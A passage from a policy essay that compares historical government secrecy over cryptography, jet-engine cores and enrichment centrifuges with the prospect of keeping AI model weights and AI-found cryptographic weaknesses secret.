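and sends 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret 7. Real systems use a product of about 600 digits, which no published method can split on existing computers.

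GCHQ kept all of this secret and made little use of it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a method of key exchange in 1976. The next year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks. It is now called RSA, after their initials, and they later founded a company to sell it. GCHQ acknowledged its earlier work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

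IBM kept another discovery secret for longer. In the early 1970s its engineers designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. By 1974 they knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An analyst encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. In a weak cipher some differences appear too often, which helps reveal the key. IBM designed DES's substitution tables to resist this attack and, at the NSA's request, didn't explain how it had chosen them. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known of it and kept it secret.

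| Discovery | Made in secret | Made or published openly | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | Stanford, 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | MIT, 1977 | 4 years |
| Key exchange over an open line | GCHQ, 1974 | Stanford, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

The average lag is seven years, but four cases are too few to predict much, and historians can't count secrets that nobody has yet rediscovered or declassified. The lags also come from a time when very few people outside government studied cryptography. Several well-funded companies now work on the same problems in AI, so a secret training method would probably stay secret for less time than these discoveries did.

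DES showed that a government can give the public the benefit of a secret without revealing it. Anyone could get the protection by using the published tables, even without understanding it. But because the tables came without an explanation, many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. Evidence that the tables had made the cipher stronger did not emerge until 1990.

The NSA had also tried to slow the academics down. In 1978 the government used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It withdrew the order within about two months, after protests. A committee of academics and NSA representatives then proposed a system for researchers to voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication.

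### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a plan to put a classified algorithm into telephones that anyone could buy. The NSA had designed the algorithm, Skipjack, with an 80-bit key, far stronger than the 56-bit key used in DES. The government wanted citizens and companies to have good encryption, but it also wanted police to be able to listen to calls with legal authority.

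Buyers got Skipjack only inside a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper, designed to resist anyone who opened it to read the circuits. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key, K. When the factory programmed a chip, the government divided K into two parts,

K = A ⊕ B,

where ⊕ means comparing A and B bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Because A was random, neither part alone gave any information about K. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to hold one part and the Treasury Department the other.

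At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation. The sending chip encrypted the temporary key with K, added its serial number and a short checksum, and encrypted the whole package with a key common to all Clipper chips. It sent this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the call. The receiving chip worked only if the checksum was correct. Police who recorded the call could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for A and B, rebuild K, recover the temporary key and listen.

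Once police had rebuilt K, they could technically decrypt every other call the chip had protected, so the public had to trust them to delete K. A thief who copied both agencies' records could have listened to any Clipper user's calls. Clipper's keys stayed in their chips for life, so a stolen key could not be replaced the way the military can replace a stolen GPS key.

Five outside cryptographers examined Skipjack under security clearances in 1993 and found no significant weakness. They also concluded that its strength didn't depend on keeping the algorithm secret. The government classified the design to prevent manufacturers from building compatible telephones without the access field. Such telephones would have given customers the NSA's best commercial-grade encryption with no way for police to listen.

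Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that two parties could still get Skipjack's full protection while leaving police with a useless access field. He tested a prototype card using the same system and found that the field's checksum was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values. A user could try made-up fields until the receiving device accepted one, which took less than an hour on average. The NSA replied that this was too slow for telephone calls, which was fair, but the delay mattered less for stored files and email.

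Blaze found the flaw in the unclassified parts of the system around Skipjack, without learning how the algorithm worked or opening a chip. A company that sold access to a classified model would face similar attacks, because customers could probe the filters and the account system for years without access to the weights. But the company could fix a hosted service quickly, whereas a flaw in the Clipper chip stayed in every telephone already sold.

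The product also sold badly. AT&T's Clipper telephone device cost more than $1,000, and the US Justice Department was the only significant buyer. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. Americans who wanted privacy could download Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. By 1996 the chip no longer mattered commercially.

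The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998 because military users needed more encryption than the makers of secure cards could supply. The Pentagon wanted to run the algorithm as ordinary software, which anyone with a copy can take apart. Within months, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had a theoretical attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. The attack didn't break the full cipher, so the earlier reviewers had been right, but the safety margin was much smaller than an outsider would have guessed.

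Secret model weights on a customer's computer would have the same problem unless the developer sealed them in hardware. Jet-engine makers also used this method for a military design.

### Export-grade encryption

While the administration promoted Clipper at home, it restricted the encryption American companies could sell abroad. US law treated strong encryption as a munition. From 1992, companies could easily export software with keys of up to 40 bits, so Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

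A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used this method on an encrypted message from the foreign version of Netscape. With about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, he found the key in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same machines would have needed nearly seven trillion trillion years to search the same fraction of 128-bit keys.

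The weak version therefore gave almost no protection against a government or a determined criminal. It did help the NSA, which could read foreign traffic with little effort as long as foreigners used American software. But foreigners increasingly had alternatives. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong algorithms.

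The rules were also hard to apply to something people could write down. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a printed book containing the source code of several ciphers but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of Pretty Good Privacy to rebuild the program legally abroad. Nobody could do that with a frontier model, because a terabyte of weights would fill hundreds of millions of pages.

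Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court in 1995. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish it. He won in the trial court, and two of three appeals judges agreed with him in May 1999. The full appeals court withdrew their decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a binding precedent.

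*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a National Research Council report published in May 1996, gave the reformers their best support. It recommended that no law restrict encryption inside the United States and that export controls be relaxed in stages, starting with free export of 56-bit DES. It also advised the government to try escrowed keys, as in Clipper, on its own systems before promoting them to others. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had clearances and received secret briefings, and those thirteen concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified material. Their conclusion is evidence against the common argument that outsiders would agree with the government if they knew what it knew.

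President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls later that year. In January 2000 the department let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries under sanctions. Foreign competition, the growth of online shopping and the court case all contributed to these changes, and it's hard to say which mattered most.

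Web servers and browsers kept the code for weak, export-grade connections long after the export limits ended, because removing old options risks breaking something. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker positioned between a browser and a website force the connection to use 512-bit RSA, the old export limit. By then, breaking such a key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. The NSA's own public website was among those affected. In May researchers disclosed a related flaw called Logjam and reported that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to it. These flaws put Americans at risk too, although the export rules were never meant to weaken their encryption.

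A developer that sells a weakened model can switch it off when it becomes a liability, because the model isn't installed on millions of other people's computers. But companies do keep old models on sale, which is how Zhipu, according to Anthropic, could fall back on an older Claude model.

### A public algorithm for top-secret data

By 1997 DES keys were too short to be secure, and NIST held an open competition for a replacement. Cryptographers from around the world submitted 15 candidates, published their designs and spent a little over two years trying to break each other's. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

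In June 2003 the US government approved AES for classified information. Agencies could use any of its three key lengths for secret files, but needed 192-bit or 256-bit keys for top-secret ones. The NSA still had to approve each product, because badly written software can leak the key even when the cipher is good. The NSA also kept some classified algorithms for its most sensitive systems.

The approval applied a rule that the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs had stated in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Files encrypted with Rijndael would still be safe if the algorithm were on every laptop in the world, including those of foreign intelligence services. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, and an agency can generate a new one instantly, give a different one to every user and destroy it afterwards.

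The commercial models that agencies already run on classified networks are more like the AES algorithm than its key. Model weights are far larger than a key (a trillion bytes rather than 32), are very expensive to produce, and must be the same in every copy. AES is therefore a precedent for using public models for secret work, but it offers little help to a government that wants the model itself to be secret.

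Cryptography also differs from AI in what the public product does. AES mainly protects its users, though the government objected that it also protected the wrong people. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers directly, so the good results of selling encryption freely are weak evidence that selling hacking tools freely would turn out well.

### The cryptography statements of December 2026

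AI companies began making cryptographic discoveries in late 2026. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several "post-quantum" standards. NIST finalised these standards in 2024 to withstand future quantum computers, which could break RSA. Anthropic had shared the results with outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best known attacks. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers.

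Two days later the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate release that day, the NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance tells these operators to remove several unapproved methods but doesn't call any of them broken.

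Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the advice in a joint statement. Neither the agencies nor the AI companies named an algorithm, but Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave his own advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected, according to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that independent experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

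Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a fuller account on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed. They didn't affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

| Question | What the companies and agencies have disclosed |
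|---|---|
| Who made the discoveries? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models |
| How much did the models do themselves? | Not disclosed |
| Which algorithms are affected? | Some in current use, not named |
| Did both companies find the same weaknesses? | Not disclosed |
| What are the companies withholding? | Their methods and the exact dates of discovery |
| Who can see the findings? | The companies reported them to the government and restricted access |

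The wording could refer to a model that found a weakness by itself or one that helped with calculations on a researcher's idea. The agencies wrote that frontier models had solved previously unsolved mathematical problems and that this ability had implications for cryptography, but they didn't describe how anyone made these particular discoveries.

According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, adds that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

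If the report is right, the request resembles the NSA's voluntary review of academic papers in the 1980s, except that the agency would be asking two companies not to do the research at all. Nobody has announced that the findings are classified. The ownership test would make classifying them difficult if the companies found the weaknesses with their own money, but not if a team found them under an NSA contract.

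The warnings asked people to change their encryption without explaining what was wrong with it, much as DES users had to accept its tables on trust. This time the recommended replacement is public, so outsiders can at least examine it. But the partial disclosure caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged as investors tried to understand the warnings.

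### How long the withheld findings can stay secret

Two companies separately found weaknesses in recent months, which suggests that others could soon do the same. If they found the same weaknesses, the gap between the first and second discovery was probably much shorter than the two to 16 years in the earlier cases. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

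GCHQ could protect its discovery by keeping a few papers secret. If a model did much of the work in 2026, keeping the results secret isn't enough, because anyone else who can use that model might reproduce them. The two companies seem to recognise this. They said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models to stop them helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards would also hinder academics whose job is to test ciphers.

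How long it is useful to keep the secret depends on how fast everyone else can change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. A June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to finish the whole migration.

Even a quick change doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this. Let x be the number of years that a message must stay secret, y the years until its owner changes to safe encryption, and z the years until an adversary can break the old kind. There is a problem if

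x + y > z.

For example, a hospital might need to keep records private for 20 years and take four years to change its systems. Records it sends just before the change must stay secret until 24 years from now. If an adversary learned to break the old encryption nine years from now, it could read everything it had recorded during those four years, including records that should stay private for up to 15 more years. Keeping the discoveries secret may increase z. The hospital can reduce y by changing sooner, but it can't get back messages that somebody has already copied.

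## The CFM56 jet engine: a military core sealed inside a civil product

Governments lost control of cryptography partly because outsiders could discover the same mathematics. A jet engine's most valuable secrets are how to design and make its metal parts, which is much harder to rediscover on paper. In the 1970s the American company General Electric (GE) put the core of a nuclear bomber's engine inside a civil engine, which it sold to airlines around the world. GE's French partner built the rest of the engine, but the US government denied the French access to the core.

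### Why GE wanted a French partner

A modern airliner engine has a large fan at the front. Most of the air from the fan flows around the core and provides most of the thrust. The rest enters the core, where a compressor squeezes it, a combustor burns fuel in it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then turns a second turbine, which drives the fan. The core is the hardest part to build because its turbine blades have to survive gas hot enough to melt them. Engineers can combine one core with different fans, so it can power a bomber or an airliner.

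*'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (Kennedy, 2019), GE's own account, reports that the French state-owned company Snecma approached GE in 1970 after unproductive talks with Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney. Snecma wanted to build an airliner engine with about 20,000 pounds of thrust. GE was already studying one that used the core of its F101, which the US Air Force had just chosen for the B-1 bomber.

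Developing the new engine would cost about $350 million. *Revised Proposal for Export of the B–1 Bomber Engine to France*, Flanigan's 1973 memorandum to President Nixon, reported that neither GE nor its American rival Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to pay for such an engine alone. Both companies also thought they needed foreign partners to keep selling in Europe.

### The refusal of 1972 and the approval of 1973

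In 1971 the government licensed GE to begin a preliminary design study with Snecma but excluded the B-1 core. GE interpreted the licence differently and discussed the core with the French, according to an interagency study in the White House file *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement* (Connor, 1976). In 1972 GE asked to export the core, along with tools and instructions for assembling and testing it.

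Nixon refused the licence. George Shultz, the treasury secretary, argued that it would give a foreign government taxpayer-funded American technology years before the F101 entered service on the bomber. The Defense Department also feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, according to a sponsored history on FlightGlobal.

In early 1973 GE proposed a compromise. It would wait until late 1974 to export the core, take charge of fitting the engine together and do the most sensitive testing in the United States. Nixon's officials still disagreed.

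| Officials | Position in 1973 |
|---|---|
| State Department | Grant the licence as GE requested |
| Defense Department | Delay the decision until after Nixon's summit with the French president; preferably refuse the licence and press for an all-American engine |
| Flanigan, Shultz, national security adviser Henry Kissinger and budget director Roy Ash | Grant the licence if France agreed to physical safeguards |

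Flanigan conceded that the venture would strengthen Snecma and might reduce American companies' market share. But he thought that without it there would probably still be no all-American engine, and that American participation would make an all-European competitor less likely.

Nixon followed his advice. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* records two conditions in the formal decision of 4 June 1973. France had to sign an agreement on physical security and the protection of the technology, and there had to be an understanding that it would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. The second condition did nothing to keep the core secret, so the licence was partly a trade bargain.

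### A royalty on each engine

The government had already spent about $100 million on the parts of the B-1 core that the civil engine would use. GE's military contract entitled it to recover about $45 million to $50 million of that from foreign commercial sales. Some officials wanted more, because GE would be using the core commercially three years earlier than the Pentagon normally allowed. GE offered $20,000 per engine, which it expected to bring in about $80 million. That implies sales of

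$80,000,000 / $20,000 = 4,000 engines.

The Defense Department wanted $100 million, half of it before GE sold anything. Flanigan pointed out that the government couldn't legally refuse a licence just because the repayment was too small, and couldn't force GE to pay more than its contract required.

By mid-2018, GE and Snecma's joint company, CFM International, had built more than 32,000 CFM56 engines, far more than the forecast of 4,000. A $20,000 royalty on each would have earned the government $640 million, but Kennedy writes that GE promised the royalty only for "several years".

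A large advance payment could have been a mistake, though, because the programme nearly failed. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, and by early 1979 the partners had spent more than $500 million without selling an engine, according to GE Aerospace's *How legendary astronaut Neil Armstrong helped launch the CFM engine*. Airlines finally ordered the CFM56 that year to replace the engines on their DC-8s. In 1980 the Air Force chose it for its tankers, so the military also benefited from the civil version.

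A government that paid to train an AI model could collect a royalty in the same way, and the company would owe little if the model sold badly. But the government would recover its money only if it let the company sell the model widely.

### The locked room in France

Under the revised plan, GE made the cores in the United States and supplied them as a "black box", without detailed information on how to design, develop or produce them. For engines assembled in France, GE shipped the core to a locked room at Snecma's plant that even Snecma's president could not enter. GE employees attached the French sections there and released the engine for finishing.

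A later Pentagon task force described the arrangement with France as protecting "Unclassified, Advanced Technology". The government therefore required strict physical security for the core without treating all the protected information as classified. It could do the same for a model's weights through a contract or an export licence, which would avoid some of the problems with clearances.

GE had reasons to accept the restrictions. It didn't expect to learn much from Snecma, and the White House file describes GE as "privately pleased" that the government had excluded its partner from the core. An AI company also wants to keep its weights from competitors, so it should welcome some government protection. It would have more reason to object if the protection limited sales or made the service much more expensive.

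The locked room probably mattered most for keeping GE's assembly and testing methods from French engineers while the technology was new. It couldn't hide the core for ever, because airline mechanics would eventually have to take the engines apart.

It is unclear when the government relaxed these rules. They were still in force in July 1976, when White House officials expected France to ask for some relief. The division of work has continued with the LEAP, the CFM56's successor. GE still assembles the elements of the core and ships some of them to Snecma's former plant at Villaroche, according to another sponsored article on FlightGlobal.

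### Rolls-Royce and the JT10D

In 1976 Pratt & Whitney asked for permission to develop a similar engine, the JT10D, with three European companies. Pratt & Whitney would own 54% of the project, Rolls-Royce 34%, Germany's MTU 10% and Italy's Fiat 2%. Pratt & Whitney was funding the technology with its own money, but it needed a licence because the rules covered even privately owned jet engine technology intended only for civil use.

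The Pentagon tentatively favored excluding Rolls-Royce from the core, as the government had done with Snecma. It then sent a task force to Rolls-Royce's sites in England. The task force concluded that "virtually all" of the critical advanced technology would flow from Pratt & Whitney to Rolls-Royce. It found that the hottest American engines ran about 200°F hotter than Rolls-Royce's. It also found that Rolls-Royce was at least two years behind in casting turbine blades and at least five years behind in one method of forging turbine discs.

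NASA considered the two companies broadly competitive. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration noted that the companies' latest large engines in airline service shut down in flight about equally often. Similar shutdown rates are weak evidence about which company had better manufacturing methods, since a less advanced engine can be just as reliable.

The task force may well have been right about the technology, but Rolls-Royce was too strong to treat like Snecma. It was one of the three leading Western engine makers, and White House officials expected it to reject a subordinate role. Snecma had accepted one because it was a smaller company trying to improve its international position. Britain also said it would regard denying Rolls-Royce an equal role as a serious setback in relations.

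By 21 July President Ford had approved the licence with conditions, which all his senior advisers supported. Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce could design the core together but share only the advanced design methods and manufacturing know-how that their tasks required. They needed government approval to transfer the technologies they called "Crown Jewels" or to develop more advanced versions. Pratt & Whitney had to protect the core technology from MTU and Fiat.

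Rolls-Royce left the project in 1977. The same four companies later worked with a Japanese consortium in another venture, International Aero Engines.

An AI developer would similarly find some hosts easier to exclude than others. It might persuade a small cloud company to stay out of a locked room containing its chips. But Anthropic would find it harder to exclude Amazon and Google, because it depends on them for chips and computing power.

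### Why a finished engine keeps its secrets

The Pentagon's task force ranked four ways of sharing engine technology by how much the recipient would learn. The AI equivalents below are approximate.

| Method | What the recipient learns | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buying finished engines | Least, because taking them apart to learn how to make them requires considerable effort | Using a model inside a sealed machine |
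| Buying manufacturing drawings | How to make particular parts, but not how to design them | Receiving the weights without the training methods |
| Licensing materials and manufacturing methods | More, including knowledge that makes copying quicker | Receiving training code and details of the data |
| Developing an engine together | Most, including design, testing and management | Putting both companies' researchers on one project |

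A finished turbine blade, for example, reveals little about how it was made. Manufacturers can make blades stronger by cooling the molten metal so that its crystals line up along the blade's length. A competitor can cut a blade open, measure its shape and identify the metals and the direction of the crystals. But the competitor still wouldn't know the exact mould, temperatures and cooling rate, or how the manufacturer consistently prevents defects.

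The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Commercial Aircraft and Jet Engines* (1991) concluded that know-how was much more important than the finished engine, and that buyers did not acquire that know-how with the engine. About 40 maintenance sites outside the United States could already take aircraft systems apart and rebuild them. The panel recommended ending national security controls on commercial aircraft and their engines because the critical technology was in the processes used to make them.

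A finished engine can still help a competitor. China reportedly used CFM56 engines it bought in the 1980s to help develop its WS-10 fighter engine, but it didn't use the WS-10 widely until about 2010. Chinese intelligence has also tried to obtain the know-how directly. In 2021 a US jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal trade secrets from aviation companies, including GE's composite fan blade technology.

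Copied weights are a complete working product. A thief who takes one engine still needs a factory and years of experience to make another, but a thief who copies the weights from one replica can run as many replicas as the available chips allow. The weights don't directly reveal how the developer trained them, so the thief may still struggle to build a better successor.

If a developer sealed its model in hardware, like the algorithm in the Clipper chip, or relied on the protected memory in some AI chips, one successful attack would let the attacker copy the whole model.

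A lead in engine technology also lasts longer than one in AI, which gives a government more time. In 1976, the Pentagon believed American companies were five to seven years ahead in some manufacturing techniques. GE's compromise delayed exports of the core by about a year, a small part of that lead. With a delay that long, the best closed AI models would lose their whole lead over open-weight ones.

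### The 2025 suspension of engines for China

China still depends on foreign engines for its C919 airliner, so the United States can pressure it by stopping deliveries. In 2025 the Commerce Department suspended GE's licences to supply Comac, the state-owned company that makes the C919. The suspension covered the LEAP-1C, a version of the engine that GE and its French partner developed after the CFM56. It lasted roughly five weeks, according to The Air Current, and also affected engines for Comac's smaller C909.

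The government lifted the suspension on 3 July, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Awesome Capital's *US lifts license suspensions for GE jet engines to China's COMAC* (2025). FlightGlobal's *USA lifts prohibition of GE Aerospace and CFM engines to China* reports that GE confirmed the change.

The suspension was one of several responses to China's limits on exports of rare earths and magnets, according to *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China*. Washington lifted it the same week as restrictions on chip design software and ethane. There is little sign that officials had suddenly decided the engine was too secret to export. Royce (2020), in *US Gives Green Light For LEAP Engine Export to China*, reported that the government had granted a licence for LEAP exports to China in April 2020.

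As with satellite images, cutting off customers gives them a reason to find another supplier. China is already developing its own engine, the CJ-1000A, for the C919.

### Secret centrifuges and commercial fuel

Uranium enrichment is a closer precedent for a classified commercial model, because the machines that make the product are classified. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, while most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 collect closer to the centre. Each centrifuge increases the proportion only a little, so an enrichment plant connects thousands of them.

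Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their joint company, Urenco, has sold enrichment to electricity companies ever since. Its customers receive the enriched uranium without seeing the centrifuges, and they can learn almost nothing from the uranium about how to build one. The French company now called Orano bought the centrifuges themselves for its own plant, from a joint venture with Urenco. The venture supplies them as sealed machines, so Orano can run the plant without learning their secret design details.

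The US Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules apply to private property and also cover enrichment technology. In 2001 the government used them on SILEX, a laser enrichment process invented by an Australian company.

Commercial fuel could still save a country with its own centrifuges a lot of the effort of making weapons material. Natural uranium has about 139 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Fuel enriched to 4% has only 24, and weapons material enriched to 90% has about one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. By the industry's usual measure, producing the 4% fuel takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, which is one reason international inspectors keep track of it. Distillation gives an AI company's customers a similar advantage, but the company can't count and inspect its model's answers as inspectors do with uranium shipments.

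Urenco also has far fewer places to guard than a company with a public AI service. It enriches uranium at four sites, one in each of its three founding countries and one in New Mexico, and its customers can wait for deliveries.

Even so, Urenco's secrets leaked. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors from 1972 to 1975. His employer asked him to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge, although he had only a limited security clearance. He took designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he helped start its enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

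Khan got the centrifuge designs by working with people who were allowed to see them, so sealing the centrifuges would not have stopped him. Pakistan then needed most of a decade to build and run enough of them to make material for a bomb. Other governments could use that time to block sales of parts, though they failed to stop the programme. A thief who copied a model's weights could be using the model within days if he already had suitable chips.
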